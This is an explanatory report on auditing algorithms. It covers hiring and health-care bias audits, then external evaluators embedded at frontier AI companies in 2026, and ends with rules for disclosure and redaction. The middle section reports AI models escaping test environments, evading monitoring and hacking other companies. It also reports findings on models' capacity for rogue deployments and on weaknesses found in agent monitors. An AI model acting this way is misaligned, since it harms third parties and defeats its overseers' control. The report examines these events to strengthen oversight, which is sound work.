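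When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, 10.62% failed the four-fifths rule for Black applicants by a gap too large to attribute to chance. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figure was 5.32% of positions. The analysis corrects for the false positives expected from hundreds of tests. Without this correction, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6%.

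The auditors checked whether pymetrics tested its models properly on a balanced group of earlier players, while the 2026 study measured how the models affected real applicants. A model can pass on the first group and fail on the second, so the study does not prove the audit wrong. The auditors had warned about this because they could not directly check whether the earlier players resembled real applicants. They were partly reassured by pymetrics's statement that it retested models in use and replaced any that failed, but the audit did not cover that retesting, and the study does not establish how well it worked.

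Both studies also depend on which applicants stated their race. pymetrics told the auditors that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey, but the later data include race for only 40.2% of applicants, so the 2026 results leave out most of them. The two figures may describe different groups, because some employers did not let pymetrics collect this information.

The data let the researchers follow the same people across employers, which an outsider sending test applications could not have done. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. pymetrics also scored a sample of applicants against 495 models for the researchers, and every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. People whom the models had rejected everywhere they applied might therefore have done better by applying elsewhere, although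 few could have known where to apply.

BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers another audit of pymetrics, carried out in the meantime under New York City's hiring law. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city appears to instruct auditors in its guidance to merge data from different positions and employers, which hides such gaps. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment on the 2026 study.

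### When the organisation using the system cooperates

An auditor can also work with a deployer, though a deployer can share only the information it has. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, helps employers find staff. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a platform from an outside vendor, and send employers a shortlist. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) followed this process through seven stages, from the arrival of a vacancy to the employer's decision. The agency supplied five years of records with about 497,000 entries, each matching a candidate with a vacancy.

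Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gaps appeared at the shortlisting stage:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low salary | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Middle salary | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| High salary | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
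| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

Women were at a disadvantage mainly in full-time and better-paid work. The records also contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach older people, its searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the data.

Galdón-Clavell could not determine what caused the gaps. TalentClue did not tell the auditor or the agency how it matched and ranked candidates. The platform lets analysts filter people by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of who used those filters or which search terms they chose. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, so differences in these could explain part of the gaps.

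The reassuring hiring figure is less reliable than the shortlisting rates because the agency did not systematically collect information on what employers did with its shortlists. Standard significance tests will also make the results look more certain than they are, because they treat every entry as independent even though the same person can appear in many entries.

A project funded by the European Union paid for the audit, and its terms limited the work to bias and fairness. This excluded privacy and governance, which the auditor had identified as possible risks, so funding from a neutral source can also narrow an audit.

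Seidelin and colleagues audited a model that estimates a Danish jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment. They could look inside the model because it belonged to the government, and they examined it in dialogue with the employment agency. *Auditing Risk Prediction of Long-Term Unemployment* (2022) reports that the official documentation did not match the code that tuned the model. An outsider with only the documentation would therefore have studied a somewhat different model. The model also used people's origin and their own guesses about how soon they would find work. The documentation did not consider what it meant to predict someone's prospects from personal characteristics. Zaccour and colleagues note that the Danish auditors urged other researchers to work with public institutions in the same way.

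### A correction developed with the maker

The clearest example of cooperation leading towards a fix comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that chooses patients with complex needs for extra care. A hospital that used it gave them the algorithm's scores and the medical records of nearly 50,000 patients.

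The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. It did not use race, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. If the algorithm had treated equally sick patients alike, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those it automatically selected for the programme, instead of 17.7%.

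The auditors could not have discovered this from the scores alone. They needed the medical records to measure how sick people were, and to explain the gap they needed to know what the algorithm predicted.

The researchers then contacted the maker, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. Together they tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Under the original version, Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk score, and the new version reduced this excess by 84%. The auditors had found the fault without the maker's help, but the maker could test a correction on far more patients than one hospital treats. The 84% figure comes from that test and does not measure how many hospitals adopted the new version or whether more Black patients received care.

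### Obstacles inside a large company

A company can agree to an audit and still find it hard to cooperate. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes 12 months of observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through an ethics audit of its use of AI. Mökander and Floridi studied the audit but did not conduct it. The main difficulties they found were only partly technical, and were familiar problems of running a large organisation.

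The company had to decide what the audit would cover. This is hard because a broad definition of AI can include ordinary statistics, while a narrow one may leave out a simple formula that affects patients.

AstraZeneca is decentralised, and its units did not all work in the same way. If one team documents every model and another keeps only the code, an auditor can't apply the same criteria to both. Unless common requirements are agreed first, the audit will mainly measure which team keeps better records.

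**Internal communication.** Managers who welcome an audit still have to explain it to the staff who will do the extra work. A team that first hears about the audit when the auditor asks for documents may well treat it as an interruption.

Counting training sessions or completed forms is much easier than showing that they led to better decisions. A company that wants to know whether decisions improved should record a few outcomes before the audit, such as how often a review changes or stops a project, and measure them again a year later.

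The same audit had these problems in addition to the missing supplier records that restricted it. These problems also help explain why the pymetrics audit went so smoothly. pymetrics was a start-up with one main product and a standard procedure for building models, so the auditors could learn the essentials in a day.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who cooperated | What cooperation made possible | Main result | Main limit |
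|---|---|---|---|---|
| pymetrics audit, 2020 | Developer | Reading the code and attacking the training process | The fairness tests worked as described | It did not cover models in use or the validity of the games |
| pymetrics data study, 2026 | Developer | Following applicants across employers | Some positions had an adverse impact that pooled data hid | Most applicants' race was unknown |
| Barcelona | Deployer, without the vendor's matching logic | Tracing candidates through five years of records | Women were at a disadvantage in full-time and better-paid work | The cause remained unknown |
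| Denmark | Public agency | Comparing the code with the documentation | The two did not match | The comparison does not show how the scores affected jobseekers |
| Health care | Hospital, then developer | Measuring illness directly and testing a correction | Predicting cost had disadvantaged Black patients | The test does not show what changed in hospitals |
| AstraZeneca | Company under audit | Watching the preparations from inside | Organisational problems were the main obstacle | One company may not be typical |

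The auditors learned most when they could compare two sources that should have agreed, such as code and documentation in Denmark, or risk scores and medical records at the hospital. An auditor planning a visit could start by listing such pairs and asking for both sources in each.

### Who volunteers for an audit

These cases do not show how common faults are among developers, because the developers or deployers chose to take part. pymetrics had built its business on a claim to fairness and had a documented process to show. A company without such a process would have had less to gain from an audit and more to fear. HireVue also chose to be audited, and it sold its products partly on fairness.

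The bias this creates can be large. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers have a serious fault in their systems. If 20 of the sound developers volunteer for an audit but only five of the faulty ones do, even perfect auditors will find serious faults in just 20% of the systems they examine. Readers who take the published audits as typical will think the industry is much sounder than it is. Selective publication can add to the bias if developers are more willing to release good results.

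Selection could also work the other way. A public agency may invite auditors because people have complained, and the Danish model was controversial before its audit. There are too few cases to calculate which effect is stronger.

It is also hard to learn what happened after an audit. The Barcelona study recommends that the agency record its search terms and demand more information from vendors, but does not report whether the agency did so. In the health-care case, the published results end with a promising test. More is known about pymetrics only because it later shared its data with other researchers. An auditor could partly address this problem with a contract that includes a paid return visit and the right to publish what it finds.

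A developer may still ignore an audit's findings. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) argues that accountability requires someone who can demand information, discuss it and impose a sanction. In most of these cases, the auditors could do the first two to some extent, but they could put pressure on the developer only by publishing their findings.

Publishing bad results may discourage other companies from cooperating, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their study will do so. They recommend that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access to hiring algorithms, as the European Union already requires of very large online platforms. Such a law would cover developers that never volunteer, and companies could no longer avoid bad results by withholding their data.

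## Outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies

In 2026, frontier AI companies began letting outside evaluators work in their offices, an arrangement that GovAI calls an embedded assessment. The evaluators use a company's internal systems, read its documents and question its staff. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested nearly finished models remotely.

### Why evaluators moved inside

Before frontier AI companies sell their newest models, they use them internally to write code, run experiments, and train and monitor other models. Apollo Research gives two examples of what could go wrong in this period, before outsiders test the finished model. A model might start running copies of itself without the company's permission or interfere with the training of its successor.

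In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their isolated environment, evaded the company's monitoring and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and broken into other organisations' systems. According to GovAI, a similar case at Meta came to light in August.

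Apollo Research correctly argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened before such tests would have been run. It is less clear that outside evaluators working inside OpenAI would have prevented it, since OpenAI's own employees had employee access and did not prevent it. Outside evaluators help only if they look where the staff have not, or if they are harder to ignore.

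GovAI argues for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies because developers' internal systems change constantly as staff retrain models and give them new tools and permissions. A developer can build a copy of these systems for remote evaluators to test, but the evaluators can't easily check that the copy still matches the original. Evaluators working on site can examine the system that is running that day.

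They can also follow up quickly. Someone who finds a strange entry in a log can ask the engineer about it the same afternoon, and may notice when an official answer doesn't match what people in the office are doing. An evaluator who finds a weakness can test the repair under real conditions. If something goes wrong later, an investigation can start sooner because the contracts are already in place and the evaluators know the systems. This could also save the company money. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had temporarily slowed its model development and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

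GovAI also argues that secrets may be safer when the evaluator works on site, because a remote evaluator's login details travel over the internet, where they might be stolen.

GovAI acknowledges that most of these benefits come from deeper access. A company could in theory give the same access to remote evaluators, as it does to its own remote staff, and evaluators working in the office would gain little without the permissions that employees have.

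### What it costs and how long it should last

Evaluators who work on site learn things the company did not plan to show them. They overhear conversations and pick up undocumented know-how, such as how engineers approach a security problem. Employees may also informally share concerns they have not raised with management. This information could be the most useful part of the visit for an auditor, though the company may see it as a leak.

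GovAI suggests seating evaluators away from unrelated work and screening the material they take out. There are precedents in banking, where European Central Bank inspectors get a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and read-only access to the relevant systems. A drawback of screening everything evaluators take out is that the company also sees their notes.

As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a company that invites evaluators takes a legal and reputational risk that a more secretive rival avoids. GovAI worries that this could make fewer companies willing to take part, or reduce the depth of access they allow.

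These arrangements also take up time for both developers and evaluators. GovAI expects the burden to be relatively heavier for evaluators, because few organisations are qualified and anyone working inside one company is not testing another company's models. By November 2026, METR had agreed to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

An assessment can last for a fixed period, continue until the evaluators have answered their questions, or run continuously. A fixed-period assessment is the easiest to plan and staff, but it can end just as the evaluators find something interesting. Its results may also soon be out of date, for example if the company replaces its monitoring program a week after the evaluators leave.

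The two sides also have to agree on who decides when an assessment happens. If the developer decides, it can choose a quiet month. Regular visits remove that choice but give staff time to prepare. Evaluators can learn the most from a visit after an incident, but by then the harm has already happened. An evaluator who can arrive unannounced sees the company closest to how it normally operates. The independent engineers in Gujarat made their repeat measurements unannounced, and evaluators who are already on site can do this easily because nobody has to let them in.

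GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Until that is possible, it suggests periodic visits of flexible length. Continuous presence suits systems that change every week, but it risks making evaluators more lenient. Supplier auditors have been more lenient with firms they had inspected before, and an evaluator who has worked alongside the same engineers for a year may find it harder to write a severe report about their work.

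### The first engagements

In March 2026, METR placed one evaluator at Anthropic for three weeks, in what GovAI describes as the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer's internal systems. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* identifies the evaluator as David Rein. Rein red-teamed (deliberately attacked to find weaknesses) part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

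This is better evidence for embedding than the Hugging Face incident, because an outsider found something that the staff had missed. But it covers only one visit to one part of one company's monitoring, and it has no comparison to show how much of the result came from being inside. Anthropic's own engineers might have found the same weaknesses with three free weeks to attack the system.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model at the time, including the model's raw chain of thought, which is the unedited text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

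According to 80,000 Hours, METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which AI agents pursue their own goals without permission. Rein had also found that the models were very bad at key parts of this process, so they could not yet do meaningful damage. The Hugging Face incident came two months after 80,000 Hours recorded that finding on May 15. Hacking another company is different from setting up a rogue deployment, so the incident does not refute METR's conclusion, but it suggests how quickly a reassuring result about AI models can become outdated.

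The second embedded assessment was a response to that incident. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved. They asked how OpenAI had compiled the data they were analysing and requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first had gaps. Remote investigators could have done the same, though probably with more delay.

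In other respects, the investigators had much less access than an employee would. They could not query the model involved, so they could not recreate the situation to see whether it would do the same thing again, or change one detail to learn what had prompted it. They had only the record of what it had done, and no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to analyze that they had to give much of the work to AI agents, which GovAI calls "often-unreliable".

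METR fairly describes the investigation as "brief" in the title. In six days, a small team can compare a company's account of an incident with the transcripts, but it has little chance of establishing the cause if the transcripts are inconclusive and nobody can test the model.

### The promise of employee-like access

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was committing to this "unilaterally", and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Elon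 Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

"Employee-like" access is ambiguous because employees' access varies widely. A company's recruiters and its chip engineers, for example, don't have access to the same files. GovAI defines it as access comparable to that of employees who carry out similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend. AI Evaluator Forum's conditions contain much the same test, which is demanding because these employees are among those with the most access.

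Anthropic moved first. On September 18, it announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with the consultancy Accenture (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic conceded that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

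Anthropic's admission is honest, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic has since said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the technology.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the six evaluators can use internal tools and systems almost as fully as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

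OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire is a company specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The table compares the main terms that the companies and evaluators have described.

| Arrangement | Team and length | Access | Limits on publication | Other terms |
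|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools and systems, at nearly the level of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report | Anthropic supplies computers and office space |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and pre-approved staff | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently | Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something |
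| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Samples of saved model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, with raw chains of thought, and selected tests | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | No payment, OpenAI approves the staff, and disputes can go to a board committee |
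| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models, which Goodfire analyses on its own platform | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

### Where OpenAI's terms fall short of the pledge

Transluce doesn't claim to have the access Altman promised. It states in its announcement that its access to OpenAI "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Apollo Research calls its project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, with "scoped rules of access".

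Critics outside the project were harsher. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx compared their position to that of an "employee" who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

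Internal messages are useful to auditors because employees write them without an auditor in mind. A formal report might record that a team fixed a fault in a monitor, while the team's messages show that two engineers doubted the fix. But messages also contain personal information, customers' secrets and plans for unreleased products, so a company has reasons to limit access. It could still let evaluators search the channels of the teams under review.

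OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors on frontier models, wrote that the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for assessing its safety claims.

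These points have some merit. An evaluator who reviews alignment tests does not need to see the whole company, and a short trial is a sensible way to find out which controls are too tight. But the lack of a standard does not explain why the access is narrower than Altman pledged, since there was no standard when he made the pledge either. And if OpenAI decides what is relevant, its evaluators are unlikely to find problems in places it has overlooked.

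Mowshowitz argues that people should welcome the agreements, because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but make clear that they don't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The agreements could satisfy the accord without meeting Altman's commitment, because the accord, as Anthropic summarises it, commits companies to much less than employee-like access.

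### How the restrictions could affect the results

The limits on publishing what employees say could affect Apollo's reports considerably. For example, if an engineer mentions that one monitor was not working for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records itself. If neither happens, Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

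The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' mistaken claims. It also gives the company some control over the claims that are hardest to document, which may be the ones that matter most. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which will probably deter employees who want to raise a concern about a manager.

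Transluce works under a different restriction. It may publish results only about released models, though it can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The main argument for bringing evaluators inside was that companies' internal use of unreleased models can be dangerous, yet under this restriction the public will learn least about those models.

Transluce will give an unredacted report, including its findings on internal models, to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to the committee, or go directly to the committee. These are good safeguards if the committee acts on what it reads. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which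 covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace.

Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. This is reasonable, since employers with valuable secrets usually screen visitors. But it would become a problem if OpenAI rejected its critics and gave "confidentiality" as the reason. Transluce could guard against this by publishing the number of people OpenAI rejected, without naming them.

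METR has more freedom in one respect, because it sets its own priorities within the training run it examines. The run is OpenAI's largest to date for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks. METR will look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, but it cannot draw conclusions about other runs from this one.

Goodfire's arrangement is closer to consulting than to auditing. Its team will monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire said no. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a firm that a developer has recently tried to buy should disclose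 that in any report about the developer. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but readers shouldn't count it as an independent check.

Apollo Research has also worked with OpenAI on training methods meant to stop models from scheming, and on how models behave when they detect that they are being tested. This gives Apollo valuable experience with OpenAI's models, but Apollo could end up assessing methods it helped to study. It would be wise to have someone else review that part of the work.

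Transluce's team was due to start in early December, and Apollo's four months will run into 2027, so it is too early to know whether the restrictions will hide anything important.

### Closer access and heavier redaction at Anthropic

METR's published results from Anthropic reveal a problem that closer access can make worse. The first was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, 2026. It was a modest review under older terms and relied only on an internal version of the report, in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked it, but it did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback.

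METR then had much deeper access to assess how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic had by then given up its veto. But Anthropic had kept the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

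Anthropic redacted nothing when it could block the whole review, but redacted a great deal after giving up that power. The most likely explanation is that METR had seen more. The earlier reviewers had read one document, while the later team had learned things that Anthropic said could "accelerate other AI developers". Evaluators who see more confidential information have to keep more of their reasoning confidential.

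METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An evaluator can do little more under such terms. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Readers could more easily have accepted METR's word if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, but other experts need to see evidence that experts could reasonably disagree about.

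Cotra (2026) had made a similar argument in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. AI companies don't usually make standard safety claims that an auditor can verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Evaluators therefore have to use their own judgement, and if the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't use it to develop better standards. Financial auditors have less of this problem because they can rely on well-known accounting rules.

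The assessment was still of some use despite the redactions. According to NPR, METR's findings about how much Anthropic was speeding up model development with AI raised concern among researchers and prompted new calls for regulation. An unfavourable conclusion can have an effect even when most of the evidence is missing, but a favourable one would have been harder for outsiders to accept.

The deeper access also led METR to question one of Anthropic's judgements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

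This disagreement is relevant to the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to judge it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff for the task and no power that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges believes an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

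The November reviews show that METR is willing to contradict Anthropic in public, but not whether it would do so if that could stop a product launch. Anthropic can also still end the arrangement. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is weakest on this point, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The objection about staff numbers also has some merit. Six people can't watch every training run at a company of Anthropic's size, so they have to choose what to examine, and the public should know what they left out.

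Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Redaction makes tests especially hard to repeat, because another team needs to know what the first one did. One remedy would be to let a second evaluation organisation, under the same duty of confidentiality, read the full evidence and publish whether it agrees.

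### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Evaluators inside a company depend on employees who will talk to them. In autumn 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how safe that is for employees.

On October 1, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's outside investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

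OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust their work required. In a later statement, included in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. It told *Fortune* there was a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

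Korbak, however, said that OpenAI had given him a reason only orally, and that the reason was the way he had dealt with METR. He added, "Talking to METR was my job." In a four-page letter published on October 8, the three denied any wrongdoing in their communication with METR. They also denied giving *The Information* the material for an article about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety.

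Wang gave a different reason for her own dismissal, saying OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had given her access to the email for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still pass on material that the company never agreed to share, so Korbak's role doesn't by itself disprove OpenAI's charge. OpenAI may also have good reasons to keep details of a personnel case private, but outsiders can't tell from its general statements whether there was a serious breach or an honest misunderstanding about what METR was allowed to see. Wang's account, if accurate, also suggests that the three dismissals did not all have the same cause.

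The dismissals may have made other employees more careful. The letter describes current staff as "afraid to speak" and calls the dismissals chilling. An engineer who has seen METR's main contact lose his job may answer an evaluator's questions as briefly as possible, or ask a lawyer first. This would make an embedded assessment less useful even if the dismissals were entirely justified.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. The first fear did not come true, since METR was among the four organisations that OpenAI announced six weeks later. The second is harder to judge, because the November terms are narrower than Altman's pledge, but that doesn't prove that the dismissals contributed.

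A safe harbour for evaluators does not protect the employees who answer their questions. One advantage of Apollo's list of approved employees is that those on it know the company has authorised them to talk. A developer could give all its staff similar certainty by putting in writing what they may tell evaluators and whom to ask when in doubt, and by promising not to punish anyone who follows the rules.

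## Reporting findings, settling disputes and repairing faults

An auditor who finds a fault usually tells the developer privately first. The developer checks the draft report for factual errors and may ask the auditor to redact sensitive passages. After publication, the developer responds and repairs the fault, and someone repeats the test. Auditors with a contract can settle most of this procedure in advance, while those without one depend on whatever channels the developer offers.

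### Private notice and the factual check

Private notice gives the developer time to repair a fault before anyone can exploit it. During its 2026 visit to Anthropic, METR found a bug that left part of the AI agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, according to GovAI. Deployers may need the same notice so that they can suspend the system until it is repaired.

The developer then gets a limited time to point out factual errors. If, for example, the auditor tested an older version of the model than the report states, the auditor should correct the report. If the developer thinks the conclusion is too harsh, it can say so in its published response.

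Readers of a revised report can't normally tell whether the auditor corrected a mistake or gave in to pressure. METR has dealt with this by publishing both versions. In May 2026, METR (2026) released its original and updated reviews of part of Anthropic's February risk report, each with an appendix on how they differed. The updated review took into account changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the risk report. METR promised a further review if the final changes affected its opinion. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had done much the same with a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers.

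A draft can also reveal that the auditor needs more evidence. METR and Redwood Research originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Early versions of their report had limitations and open questions, so OpenAI agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days.

### Four levels of disclosure

GovAI describes four levels of public disclosure. The table shows what each lets an outsider judge.

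| What the public gets | What an outsider can judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even whether an audit took place | The developer faces no public pressure to make repairs |
| A notice that gives the developer's name and the purpose and dates of the review | That someone examined the developer, and when | People may mistake the notice for approval |
| A summary of the scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | How serious the auditor considers the faults, and how much the auditor could examine | Readers can't check the evidence |
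| A detailed report that adds the methods, evidence and reasoning | Whether the evidence supports each conclusion | It takes longer to prepare and contains more that the developer may want to redact |

The third level requires the two sides to agree on what to leave out. GovAI gives the example of a near miss that exposed an important weakness. A developer could argue that an incident that harmed nobody doesn't belong in a short report.

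GovAI recommends detailed reports at least every three months for evaluators who work inside frontier AI companies. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises against reporting details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or undermine the validity of the evaluation. The last category includes the auditor's test questions, but an auditor can still describe the kinds of questions and print a few examples.

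### Redaction and suppression

AI Evaluator Forum would let developers redact only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Developers could make almost any embarrassing fact fit one of these categories.

Suppose an AI company claims its monitor catches nearly every attempt by its AI agents to break the rules. An auditor plants 200 harmless test cases, and the monitor misses 70 (35%). Most of the misses happen because the monitor reads only part of the agents' activity, selected by a secret formula that competitors would love to have. The company asks the auditor to remove the formula, everything that depends on it, and the 35% miss rate from its report.

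| Passage in the draft | May the company redact it? | What the auditor can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | Yes, because it is a trade secret | The monitor reads only part of the activity, and most misses were in the rest |
| Instructions for avoiding the monitor | Yes, until the company repairs it | A way to avoid the monitor exists, and the company knows about it |
| A log extract that names a customer | Yes, the name | The extract without the name |
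| The 35% miss rate | No | The monitor missed 70 of 200 test cases |
| The conclusion that the company's claim is wrong | No | The monitor did not perform as claimed in these tests |

One way to tell redaction from suppression is to ask whether the company would have objected to publishing the same kind of fact if it had been favourable. The company would want to keep its formula secret whatever the result. But it would have advertised a miss rate of 2%, so it can't call a miss rate of 35% a trade secret.

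Publishing an exact number sometimes reveals a secret. If a competitor could use the exact miss rate to work out how much activity the monitor reads, the auditor could instead write that the monitor missed "more than a quarter" of the cases. This protects the formula and still tells readers that the company's claim was wrong.

The auditor should also mark each gap and explain whether it affects the conclusions. GovAI notes that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* left out some supporting context without marking every omission. In its updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR tried to indicate wherever its conclusions relied on non-public evidence, including five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report. The biosecurity evaluator SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information in a draft but doesn't let them hide poor performance. Where public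 disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report alongside the developer's, so that its findings are harder to take out of context.

These rules are useful only if the contract supports them. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms. Under such a clause, the auditor in the example would have no grounds for keeping the 35% figure, because a new test result is non-public until someone publishes it.

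### Clauses that block publication

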